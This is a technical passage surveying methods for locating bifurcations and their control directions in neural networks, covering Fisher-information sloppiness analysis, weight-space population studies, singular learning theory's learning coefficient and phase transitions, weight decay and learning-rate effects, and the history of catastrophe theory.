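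The experiment tests the state side of the factorisation more directly than the weight side. Hazelden and Shea-Brown projected the effect of every parameter onto the critical eigenvectors at each step and followed the accumulated result, rather than inserting the gradient of μ. The two procedures agree at a fold, since the projected effect is lᵀ∂F/∂θ, but they can differ at a pitchfork. The planted pitchfork had zero biases, but they still measured the effects of the bias parameters. Activations are near zero close to the bifurcation, and a weight acts only by multiplying an activation, so the biases should have a much larger effect than the weights. The dominant direction would then be the one that breaks the symmetry, whereas μ measures the critical multiplier, which does not depend on the biases to first order.

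The low error is weak evidence of how often trained networks meet the theorem's conditions, because the bifurcations were planted. Each test network had one critical multiplier or pair, only weakly coupled to the rest, and its type was known in advance. Hazelden and Shea-Brown do not claim that random networks generally show such a clean separation. They expect the approximation to be less accurate when several bifurcations lie close together, when the critical direction interacts strongly with the others, or when changing inputs drive the transition. To compute the control direction in a trained network, someone must first find the relevant fixed point and follow it until a multiplier reaches the unit circle, because the calculation needs the eigenvector l at that point.

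## The case that the direction can be found without normal forms

The calculation in the previous section needs a fixed point, its critical eigenvector and the type of bifurcation, and all three may be hard to obtain in a large trained network. Anderson and Transtrum (2023), in *Sloppy model analysis identifies bifurcation parameters without normal form analysis*, agree with the theory that a few combinations of parameters control the behaviour, but argue that measuring sensitivity finds them more easily than reducing the equations does. Equations for real systems are rarely in normal form to begin with, and the change of coordinates that would put them in that form can take several papers to work out or may have no closed expression. Running the system and recording how its behaviour responds to each parameter avoids the need for that change of coordinates.

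### Stiff and sloppy combinations

The standard tool for this is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a model has P parameters and we record M numbers from a run. Let J be the M × P matrix of derivatives of the recorded numbers with respect to the parameters. If random noise of unit size blurs each recording, the Fisher information matrix is

I = JᵀJ,

and a small parameter change δθ moves the recordings by a squared distance of δθᵀIδθ. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, describe the matrix as a way of measuring distance between parameter settings by how easily an observer could tell their predictions apart.

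Each eigenvector of I is a combination of parameters. A combination with a large eigenvalue is called stiff, meaning that the outputs change a lot when it changes, and one with a small eigenvalue is called sloppy. Anderson and Transtrum describe models in which one unit of change along a stiff combination has as much effect as a million units along a sloppy one.

In the one-neuron network h → tanh(wh + b), with w = 2 and only the settled activation recorded, J is a single row containing the responses to w and b. At b = −0.4 these are 0.40 and 0.45, so the stiff direction is (0.40, 0.45), with eigenvalue 0.36. As b moves from −0.4 to 0.001 above the fold, the eigenvalue rises to about 120, and the angle between the stiff direction and the normal to the fold curve shrinks from about six degrees to less than one. Rerunning the network with slightly different values of w and b would reveal the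 stiff direction even to someone who didn't know a fold was near.

For a recurrent network whose activations we record, J is the matrix that Hazelden and Shea-Brown factorised. Their theorem therefore gives one reason to expect a single stiff direction near a codimension-one bifurcation.

But stiff directions are also common where there is no bifurcation. Quinn and colleagues report that in many scientific models the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. One of their simplest examples is a sum of two decaying exponentials, exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). When the two rates are nearly equal, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the curve, while raising both changes it a lot. The model therefore has a stiff combination of parameters and a sloppy one, even though its behaviour never changes abruptly.

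### Lengthening the observation window

Anderson and Transtrum therefore look at how the eigenvalues change as the observation window grows. They keep the number of samples fixed and spread them over a longer and longer run. Their introductory example is

y(t) = θ₁ + exp(−θ₂t) + exp(θ₃t),

with θ₂ positive and θ₃ at zero. Changing θ₁ shifts late samples as much as early ones, so its importance stays constant, and they call such a direction relevant. The decay rate θ₂ stops mattering once its exponential has died away, which makes it irrelevant. The response to θ₃ equals t and so grows without limit, and they call this hyperrelevant. The idea had a precursor in *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018), which followed Fisher eigenvalues over time to find a few effective parameters in a model of protein filaments.

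To test the idea on bifurcations, Anderson and Transtrum added higher-order terms to the normal forms as distractions and solved for the sensitivities exactly at the bifurcation. The table gives the leading long-time behaviour of their solutions, where α is the coefficient of the first added term.

| Equation | Response of y to r | Fisher entry for r | Response of y to α (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
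| Fold: dy/dt = r + y² + αy³ | t/3 | t²/9 | ln t / t² |
| Pitchfork: dy/dt = ry − y³ + αy⁴ | √(t/8) | t/8 | 1/(2t) |
| Transcritical: dy/dt = ry − y² + αy³ | 1/2 | 1/4 | ln t / t² |

In the fold, where r is an added constant, the response to r reaches about 333 by t = 1,000, while the response to α is about seven millionths. The transcritical form behaves differently because r acts only by multiplying y, which fades as 1/t. The eigenvalue for r levels off, while all the competing eigenvalues fall. When the Hopf bifurcation is written in terms of radius and angle, its radius has the same growth rate as the pitchfork.

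In a simulation of the pitchfork with five added terms, the highest-order term dominates the stiffest parameter combination in time windows shorter than about 10 units, and r dominates it in longer ones. The initial state eventually becomes the least important parameter, which Anderson and Transtrum use as a sign that the run has lasted long enough. They then count the eigenvalues that do not fall to get the codimension, and use the squared entries of the corresponding eigenvectors as each parameter's share in the bifurcation.

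They also tried equations that are not in normal form. One of them,

dx/dt = r ln x + x − 1 + higher powers of (x − 1),

has a transcritical bifurcation at x = 1 when r = −1, though a reader might not see it at a glance. The analysis found one level eigenvalue, dominated by r. When they replaced the 1 in the polynomial terms by an adjustable α, a second direction appeared and its eigenvalue grew. This agrees with theory, because once α moves away from 1 the fixed point is no longer guaranteed and can vanish in a fold.

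Their biological example is a two-variable model of glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar in cells, in which concentrations either settle or oscillate. Two rate constants, a and b, determine which happens, and a curve in the (a, b) plane separates the two regimes. The analysis attributed the bifurcation almost entirely to a. They had set a to 1/8, the highest value of a on that curve. The curve runs parallel to the b axis there, so its normal points along a, in agreement with the analysis.

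In the Rössler system, three equations that become chaotic through repeated doublings of an oscillation's period, the growing direction lay mainly along a parameter called a. The researchers had expected another parameter, b, to matter most, having approached the region of rapid doubling by lowering b, as textbooks do. They then simulated many nearby settings and found thin sheets of regular behaviour stacked between layers of chaos in the a direction, which confirmed the analysis. The parameter being changed when a bifurcation occurs therefore need not be the one that most affects it.

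### Where the growth is ambiguous

Oscillation causes the most troublesome confusion, because changing the frequency produces a timing error that grows over time, as in the Neimark–Sacker networks. For a recording of cos(ωt), the amplitude of the response to ω is t, so the Fisher entry grows as t², the same rate as at a fold. In the glycolysis model, one of the nuisance parameters added for the test produced such a direction. Anderson and Transtrum discount it because they know it affects only the period, and they recommend rewriting the equations to make the period a parameter.

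A level eigenvalue is also ambiguous, because it may indicate either a transcritical bifurcation or a parameter that moves a fixed point without affecting its stability. Locating the fixed point numerically and subtracting it from the trajectory is meant to remove the second possibility, but this brings back part of the work that the method was designed to avoid.

The result is also less clear away from the bifurcation. With the pitchfork's r at 0.01 or −0.01, the eigenvalue grows only from about t = 10 to t = 100. It then falls if r is −0.01, where the state always returns to zero, and levels off if r is 0.01, where r sets the final state. The clear results above come from systems placed exactly at the bifurcation, so the user has to know roughly where it is.

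Two of the method's checks fail for chaotic systems. The initial state always matters, and the boundary between regular and chaotic behaviour may be fractal, so it would have no normal vector for an eigenvector to match. Anderson and Transtrum also exclude saddle points, which attract in some directions and repel in others, and changes from one kind of instability to another. The choice of units can also change the eigenvectors.

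None of their examples is a neural network or has more than about ten parameters. The method should still work on a recurrent network, because finding the few stiffest eigenvectors requires only products of J with vectors, not the full matrix. A more serious difficulty is that a large network may have many stiff directions unrelated to the change of interest.

### Reading bifurcations from a population of networks

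Göbel and Cheng (2026), in *Bifurcations from Weight Space*, look for bifurcations in the weights of trained networks without using the governing equations in the analysis. They train many small networks to forecast a physical system, each at a different value of a physical parameter, and look for the values at which the weights change fastest.

Göbel and Cheng's main example is the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of convection. As its parameter ρ rises past about 24.74, two fixed points lose stability in a Hopf bifurcation, and trajectories settle onto a chaotic attractor. They first trained a single forecaster on trajectories with ρ ranging from 10 to 35. They then made 800 copies and fine-tuned each on trajectories from one value of ρ, which gave 800 lists of 7,857 weights.

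A second system of networks, which they call JEPAWG, learned a smooth map from ρ to the weights. It converts both ρ and a list of weights into 16 numbers and learns to predict the weights' numbers from those of ρ. A decoder then turns the prediction back into a full list of weights θ̂(ρ). The quantity of interest is the size of the derivative,

G(ρ) = ‖dθ̂/dρ‖.

Over five training runs of JEPAWG, G peaked at ρ = 24.51 ± 0.23. Göbel and Cheng did not expect the peak to fall exactly at ρ = 24.74, where the fixed points lose stability, because the training data begin to change earlier. The chaotic set already attracts some trajectories from about ρ = 24.06.

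The smooth map is essential to the result. The derivative of the raw fine-tuned weights showed no discernible peak, because noise from the individual training runs obscured it. There was also no discernible peak for another network that generates forecasters' weights from ρ but is trained only on forecast errors, although its forecasts were as good. When Göbel and Cheng added up to ten random parameters with no effect on the dynamics, at most 0.1% of JEPAWG's squared derivative lay along them.

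The Hénon map, a two-variable system that reaches chaos through period doubling, provided a finer test. Each doubling is a flip bifurcation of a longer cycle, and the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a ratio that tends to the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.669. G peaked near each of the first five doublings. The ratios of the detected gaps were 4.97, 4.15 and 4.49, against true values of 4.81, 4.49 and 4.65. These estimates are rough, and they depended on knowing in advance where chaos begins, because the networks were spaced evenly in the logarithm of the distance to that point.

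In a global bifurcation, a trajectory leaving one saddle point lands exactly on a path that leads into another, or back into the same one. This rearranges the flow over a wide region while every fixed point keeps its stability, so the multipliers obtained by linearising around the fixed points do not reveal it. The Lorenz system has such a bifurcation, called a Bykov T-point, at ρ ≈ 30.87 and σ ≈ 10.17. Göbel and Cheng found a ring of raised G around this point, where the calculation in the previous section could not have been applied.

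Comparing weights across networks is possible only if equivalent networks have similar weights, and ordinarily they do not. Reordering the channels in a layer, together with their connections, gives a different list of weights for the same function. A layer of 22 channels, the width used here, has about 10²¹ orderings. Networks trained separately at neighbouring values of ρ would probably end up with different orderings, and the difference between their weights would reflect this more than the physics. Starting every copy from the same trained forecaster and fine-tuning it only briefly tends to keep the ordering the same across copies. Göbel and Cheng call this an approximate fix and do not prove that it works.

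In JEPAWG's first application, *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) handled the problem more explicitly, by converting each network's weights to a standard representative of all their equivalent versions. The networks were trained to sample from a model in quantum field theory, and the rate at which the converted weights changed peaked along that model's phase transition. They also built a population from two separately initialised networks, each covering half of the parameter range. The weights jumped where the halves met, although the physics there was continuous, so a change of initialisation could be mistaken for a transition.

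These weights reflect bifurcations in the system being modelled, not in the network's own behaviour. The control parameter, ρ, belongs to the Lorenz equations, and the weights result from training at each value of ρ. The equations vary smoothly with ρ, even at the Hopf point, but the region that trajectories visit changes quickly, and so does the region where the forecaster has to be accurate. A peak in G therefore reflects the training data.

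The derivative dθ̂/dρ is a direction in weight space, and moving a forecaster's weights along it should make its forecasts resemble those for a different ρ. A forecaster that runs on its own predictions is also a dynamical system, so an accurate one might bifurcate near the same value of ρ as the system it forecasts. Göbel and Cheng did not search for bifurcations in these runs or test whether this direction controls them. We can use their result to choose which values of ρ to examine, but we still don't know which of the 7,857 weights would steer an abrupt change in one network.

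### Sensitivity without a bifurcation

The main objection to both methods is that high sensitivity alone does not establish a bifurcation. Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola (2026), in *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation*, provide evidence for and against this objection. They studied a model of dryland vegetation with a fold where the water supply equals twice the plants' death rate. Above that water supply, the land can end up green or bare, depending on how much vegetation it starts with. They mapped the total Fisher information over water supply and starting vegetation, and the map clearly showed the fold's structure.

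The highest values, however, lay along the border between starting states that lead to green land and those that lead to desert. This border continues far above the fold. A run that starts beside it is extremely sensitive to the parameters because a slight change in them sends it to the other outcome, even though no equilibrium is about to appear, vanish or lose stability. A language model that gives two answers nearly equal probability could be sensitive for a similar reason.

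Sensitivity can also identify the wrong direction at a real bifurcation. In *Unraveling phenotypic variation in multiscale behavioral dynamics*, Sridhar, Wyart and Costa (2026) added random noise to the cusp and calculated the stiff combination of its two controls. The stiff direction ran parallel to the fold curve when they compared complete trajectories, but perpendicular to it, as the control direction should, when they recorded only whether the state was positive or negative.

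The earlier cusp example, dx/dt = −x³ + ax + b, helps explain this. At a = 1 and b = −0.385, the upper valley is about to vanish. But over a long run with weak noise, the state spends nearly all its time in the lower valley, at x = −1.155. The rate of change there responds to a and b in the ratio −1.155 to 1, so the stiff direction is (−1.155, 1). This direction lies within 11 degrees of the fold curve and almost at right angles to the direction that crosses it. The complete trajectories contain more information than the two labels, but most of it is about the lower valley, which survives.

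Anderson and Transtrum can reply that they rely on growth over time, not on the size of an eigenvalue, and that they follow a run that settles on the state about to disappear. Their results near the pitchfork also suggest a stricter test, repeating the analysis at several distances from the suspected bifurcation. Growth caused by a nearby loss of stability should last longer as the system gets closer to the bifurcation, whereas growth caused by a change in frequency continues at any distance. The test requires more runs and some way of moving the system closer.

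Göbel and Cheng also concede that a peak indicates a reorganisation of the observed dynamics, "not necessarily a bifurcation". When they varied both σ and ρ, the ridge in G left the Hopf curve at higher σ and moved towards the onset of chaos. They reply that the method narrows a search. A peak shows where further simulation is worthwhile, and a separate calculation can then determine what happens there. For a local bifurcation, that calculation involves finding the fixed point or cycle and checking its multipliers. At the T-point, they traced the connecting trajectories on a grid of 600 by 600 parameter settings, and the ring in G lay on the innermost turns of the spiral that those trajectories form.

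## The case that training landscapes are too degenerate for normal forms

Thom's theorem covers downhill motion such as training with short steps, but it requires critical points of finite codimension. The minima of a neural network's loss usually don't meet this requirement, because many weight settings compute the same function and the best settings therefore tend to form long valleys instead of separate points.

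Statisticians call such models singular. In a 2009 book, Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory, which describes how they learn. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Liam Carroll and colleagues have since applied it to abrupt changes during neural network training. In their account, the important properties of a critical point are its loss and how degenerate it is. The argument applies only to training, where the weights are the state, and leaves open whether normal forms describe a trained recurrent network.

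### Valleys of equally good weights

Reordering the units in a layer is the least troublesome symmetry, because the reordered copy of the weights lies some distance away and each minimum can still be an isolated point. Rescaling causes more difficulty because it can be done continuously. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, so dividing its outgoing weights by k leaves the network's output unchanged. As k varies, the weights trace a curve of constant loss. A layer of 1,000 ReLU units has 1,000 independent rescalings.

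Surplus weights add far more flat directions. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the loss. More generally, fitting N numbers exactly imposes N conditions on P weights, which typically leaves a surface of solutions with P − N dimensions. A network with a million weights that fits 10,000 numbers exactly would have about 990,000 flat directions at its minimum.

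*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the "embedding principle", which holds that the landscape of a wide network contains the critical points of every narrower one, often as saddles or valleys. It also covers the low-loss paths that researchers have found between the minima that different training runs reach. The review suggests that the landscape may be essentially a single connected basin if we count symmetric copies as one.

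### Why a valley has infinite codimension

Normal forms work for the cusp potential x⁴/4. A slight change of coordinate, from x to x + εφ(x), alters this potential by about εφ(x)x³, so any small perturbation with a factor of x³ amounts to a relabelling of x. A constant term does not affect the slope. That leaves only the terms x and x², whose coefficients are the cusp's two controls, so its codimension is two.

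Without a penalty, the two-weight network has loss ½(uv − 1)². Its derivatives, v(uv − 1) and u(uv − 1), are both zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. To first order, a change of coordinates therefore cannot change the loss on that curve, so it cannot absorb a perturbation that varies along it. A function can vary along a curve in infinitely many independent ways, so no finite list of controls covers them all.

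### The local learning coefficient and the free energy

Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum w\* whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The number m, the multiplicity, has a smaller effect. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the threshold tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate. At an ordinary minimum with d weights and positive curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. Three losses with two weights show the range:

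| Loss near the minimum | Minima | Codimension | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | one point | zero | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | one point | two (a cusp) | 3/4 |
| x² | a whole line | infinite | 1/2 |

The last two have the same curvatures, one positive and one zero, so measures based on curvature cannot tell a quartic direction from a completely flat one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer the LLC.

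The theory's main result concerns Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all weight settings instead of choosing one. After n training examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on the examples and φ is the probability assigned beforehand. In the region around a minimum, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest value contribute much. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is roughly n^(−λ). The region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total contribution, is therefore

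F ≈ nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. Most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy.

Under the formula, with few examples, a highly degenerate region can be more probable than a region with lower loss. Because n grows faster than log n, the region with lower loss eventually becomes more probable, even if its LLC is higher. The probability shifts quickly from one region to the other around the value of n at which their free energies are equal, and the theory calls this shift a phase transition.

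Such a transition, controlled by the amount of data n, resembles the cusp under Maxwell's convention, where the state always occupies the deeper valley and jumps when the two are equally deep. Neither valley has to vanish or lose stability. The control direction therefore cannot be calculated, because the calculation starts from an eigenvector whose multiplier has reached the unit circle.

### Polygons in a toy model

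*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this account on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six numbers, called features, into two and then reconstructs them. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and each training input has a single non-zero feature with a value between 0 and 1. W has two weights for each feature, so we can draw the features as six arrows in a plane. The 12 weights and six biases make 18 parameters.

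At many critical points of the loss, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The network represents all six features in a hexagon but only five in a pentagon. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the output unchanged, so the hexagon has one flat direction and an LLC of 17/2. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary, which adds three flat directions and lowers the LLC to 14/2. If the unused bias is instead fixed at a particular positive value, the loss falls and the LLC rises.

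| Critical point | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive unused bias | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The two main terms of the free energy put the transition from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues included an estimate of the smaller terms and predicted about 600. They then sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each size, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700. The quantitative prediction succeeded, but the size of the correction shows that the smaller terms matter a lot at this scale.

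They also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The loss repeatedly settled on plateaus whose heights matched the loss at known critical points, then dropped quickly to the next plateau. In the chains of transitions below, the number is how many corners the polygon has. Each plus sign marks an unused feature with a positive bias, for which the network always outputs the feature's average value, 1/12. Each minus sign marks a corner whose bias is so negative that the network outputs zero for that feature.

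- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

In every transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as in a typical Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues started one set of runs near four-cornered critical points to make such transitions easier to see, so we can't infer from the list how often they occur when training starts from ordinary random weights.

The clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, did not appear in training. Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of transition need not correspond, since two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. They propose the weaker "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that a Bayesian transition between the same regions underlies every transition in training. Their analysis supported this for all the observed transitions except two between four-cornered points, where it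 was inconclusive.

Within a single training run, the landscape doesn't change, because the data, learning rate and loss function stay the same. The weights slow down near one critical point, leave it along a downhill direction and approach another. The resulting drops in loss therefore require no bifurcation in the training dynamics.

### Transitions that lower the learning coefficient

Later work has shown that the LLC does not always rise. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of two small transformers, one trained on language (about 3 million parameters) and one on linear regression (about 50,000). They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change, such as learning common word sequences or forming the circuit that lets a language model continue a repeated pattern. The LLC rose in some stages and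 fell in others. Hoogland and colleagues focus on how degeneracy changes during a stage, and contrast this with bifurcation theory's focus on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages.

The LLC falls most clearly in grokking, where a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53. On average over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on new data rose sharply and accuracy on the training data hardly changed. The free energy formula allows for this because, when two regions have the same training loss, it favours the one with the lower LLC.

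Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these do not predict the fall, so the evidence for it comes from the measured curves. For this network, the formula for a typical solution that generalises gives about 80,900, while the one for a memorising solution gives at most about 27,100. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, which may explain the mismatch. They also note that a trained solution may be less complex than the typical case.

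They also warn against treating the number of examples as training time. The dataset stays the same throughout grokking, so the free energy can be used to rank the competing solutions but not to predict when gradient descent will move between them. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the change in free energy predicts the timing, a hypothesis adapted from a law of chemical reaction rates. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Larger drops in free energy went with longer waits, as the hypothesis predicted, but the fit was weak. For 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier, which these experiments did not measure.

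Results on the toy model also vary. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports that the LLC fell by a factor of 3.3 across the main transition, whereas Chen and colleagues saw it rise. The 2026 experiment used a different optimiser and gave some features more importance than others. Its "before" measurement also came from the initial weights, which are not a critical point, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings on transitions between polygons. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) finds the original pattern, with rapid falls in regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) accompanying rapid rises in the LLC.

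Some of this disagreement may come from how the LLC is measured. To estimate it, researchers add noise to gradient descent, tether the weights to a chosen point, and record how far the average loss rises. The theory defines the LLC only at local minima, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training. At some very degenerate points in the toy model, the estimator returned negative values, which a true LLC cannot have, though Chen and colleagues found that it still ranked the points correctly.

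### Isolating the minima with weight decay

The penalty on large weights in the two-weight example, known as weight decay, replaces the valley with separate minima. With any positive target y in place of 1, the loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − y)² + ½c(u² + v²).

The pitchfork now occurs at c = y, and for any c between 0 and y the only minima are two isolated points, u = v = ±√(y − c). The curvature at each is 2c along the old valley and 2(y − c) across it. Both are positive, so the codimension is no longer infinite.

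But weak weight decay has a noticeable effect along the valley only over long training runs. With y = 1, c = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement across the valley shrinks by about a fifth at each step. A displacement along the valley takes about 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the valley is effectively flat over a run of 1,000 steps.

Larger networks keep some of their flat directions even with strong weight decay. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) analysed linear networks (those with no activation function) of any width and depth. With one hidden layer, lowering the penalty produces a sequence of continuous transitions. At each transition, the network starts to learn one more direction in the relation between inputs and outputs, beginning with the strongest. With one input, one output and two hidden units, the minima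 form a circle. Weight decay reduces the number of flat directions from three to one, and the last remains because rotating the hidden units changes neither the output nor the penalty. A network with 100 hidden units that has learned three directions in the input-output relation still has 294 flat directions.

Rotations are fairly easy to handle. Since every point on the circle computes the same function, we can treat the circle as one state and follow only the distance s from the origin. When the incoming and outgoing weights match, s obeys the same pitchfork equation as the weights in the two-weight network. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they called the hexagon non-degenerate apart from its symmetries. But the pentagon is still degenerate after this step, because its unused arrow can vary in ways that are not symmetries of the whole network.

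Depth can even restore the fold. With three weights in a row and a target of 1, the loss is ½(uvz − 1)² + ½c(u² + v² + z²). As c rises to 0.472, the learned solution meets a saddle and vanishes, and the output drops from 0.25 to zero. If c then falls, weights that have settled at zero stay there, because zero remains a minimum for every positive c. Ladewig and colleagues found the same discontinuous transitions and hysteresis in deeper linear networks generally.

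Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, extended the argument to a two-layer network whose activation function mixed the identity and tanh. The control parameter was the share of tanh. The network had five inputs and ten hidden units, and Alexander fixed the output weights, leaving 50 trainable weights. With no tanh, the output depends on only five combinations of these weights, so 45 directions are flat. A penalty of strength 0.004 gave each of these directions a curvature of 0.004.

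As the share of tanh increased, the smallest curvature fell, reaching zero at a share of about 0.72. The reduced equation there was close to a pitchfork, with a weak quadratic term because tanh has zero second derivative at the origin. A computer proof checker confirmed the number of flat directions and the effect of the penalty, but not the bifurcation formulas.

This is good evidence that a normal form can describe a landscape that was highly degenerate before the penalty. It is weaker evidence about abrupt change in training, because the loss varied smoothly through the bifurcation and ordinary training runs don't increase the share of tanh. The next-smallest curvature was only about 0.0006, so at least one other direction also relaxed very slowly, and the reduction to a single variable holds only close to the bifurcation.

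### Gradient descent with long steps

The discussion so far has assumed that steps are short enough for training to behave like smooth downhill motion. With longer steps, gradient descent can bifurcate even though the landscape stays the same. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is that curvature, not the LLC. As η increases, the minimum first loses stability at η = 2/λ.

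In the two-weight network with y = 1 and no weight decay, the curvature across the valley is u² + v². At u = v = 1 it is 2, so the limit on η is 1. At u = 2 and v = 0.5, the loss is also zero, but the curvature is 4.25 and the limit is 0.47. With η = 0.5, training can settle at the first point but not the second. The learning rate therefore affects which zero-loss solutions training can settle at.

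Just above the limit, a flip bifurcation occurs. If both weights start equal and η = 1.1, they end up alternating between 0.81 and 1.12, and the output alternates between 0.66 and 1.25. The multiplier along the valley is exactly 1 at every learning rate, which violates the flip normal form's assumption that no other multiplier has size one. Weight decay lowers this multiplier to 1 − 2ηc, which satisfies the assumption.

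Some sharp effects of the learning rate are not flip bifurcations. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) studies a solvable linear model in which one informative pattern separates from the random background during training. The separation can happen after a single update or after a delay, depending on the learning rate and how widely the initial weights vary.

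### The controls of a training run

If the weights are the state, the control direction lies in the space of data and hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. The two-weight pitchfork occurs where the weight decay c equals the target y, so raising one has the same effect on the bifurcation as lowering the other by the same amount. With c = 1, the network learns nothing at y = 0.9 but reaches weights of ±0.32 at y = 1.1. The critical direction in weight space, u = v, shows only where the weights will go. With h hidden units, h directions become unstable at once, and the initial weights determine which combination of them the network follows.

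Further training undoes a small change to the weights, except along a valley, where the change lasts but doesn't affect the output. A large change can have a lasting effect on the output when two different solutions coexist. In the three-weight network with c = 0.4, raising all the weights from zero to more than 0.44 lets training reach the learned solution. This change selects between two minima that coexist only for some values of c.

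Finding the transition doesn't reveal which weights are involved, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, points out that a sharp change in overall loss or accuracy need not involve an abrupt change in any single component.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore look for a direction in which to change the training data. They measure how a small change dh in the data mix shifts a set of quantities μ that reflect the network's internal structure, and write the result as dμ = χ dh. Inverting this relation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. In a small language model, giving more weight to the text this calculation selected made the circuit for repeated patterns form sooner, and giving it less weight delayed or prevented the circuit.

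In another experiment, two algorithms for classifying strings of brackets fitted the training data perfectly. One checked that the brackets were properly nested, and the other only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet reweighted the examples to raise the LLC of the unwanted algorithm, and the share of trained networks using each algorithm shifted. The calculation assumes gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning, which they describe as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

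## The case for caution from the history of catastrophe theory

In the 1970s, catastrophe theorists offered normal forms as a general account of abrupt change. They applied the fold, the cusp and related forms to embryos, prisons, wars and stock markets, but within about a decade most scientists outside mathematics had lost interest. Thom's theorem was still valid. The problem was deciding what the controls are in a particular system, which the theorem does not specify. Anyone looking for the weights that steer a network has to make the same decision.

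### From embryology to a general method

Thom, who won the Fields Medal in 1958 for work in topology, came to applications through biology. He developed catastrophe theory at a series of small conferences organised by the embryologist C. H. Waddington, where the puzzle was how an almost uniform mass of cells turns into an embryo with specialised parts. Deakin (2006), in *History of Mathematics*, recalls Thom's view that biologists and social scientists were wrong to copy physics and would do better to classify than to measure. Thom took geometry as his model, where a few axioms organise many facts. Deakin concedes that a theory of this kind describes but does not predict.

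Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, credits Zeeman with naming catastrophe theory and with most of the quantitative models that later drew criticism. In his 1976 article, Zeeman told readers that they could use the seven forms without following the proof. He also wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect, a catastrophe must describe the process.

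The theorem does not imply that every system with the marks of a cusp moves on a smooth potential. A thermostat might turn a heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. The heater then shows four of Zeeman's five marks of a cusp: it switches abruptly while the temperature changes slowly, it has two modes, it has no states between them, and it shows hysteresis. But it follows a rule with two thresholds and does not move downhill on any smooth potential.

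The method still spread quickly. Isnard and Zeeman offered their examples to social scientists as a way to model sudden changes that had seemed impossible to treat mathematically. *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* (Jones, 1975) presented the method as a source of comprehensive qualitative models for ecology. Rosser's survey includes a butterfly model of the revival of medieval cities and a parabolic umbilic model of urban slums.

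### A dog and a stock exchange

The best known of these models concerns a dog that may attack or flee. Zeeman used two controls, rage and fear, and one state, which runs from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. He took the controls from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had proposed that a dog shows rage by opening its mouth or baring its teeth, and fear by flattening its ears. Rage alone leads to attack and fear alone to flight. Zeeman reasoned that when both are strong, the dog will either attack or flee and is least likely to remain neutral. From this assumption he inferred the whole cusp surface. The normal factor is roughly rage minus fear, and the splitting factor is roughly their sum.

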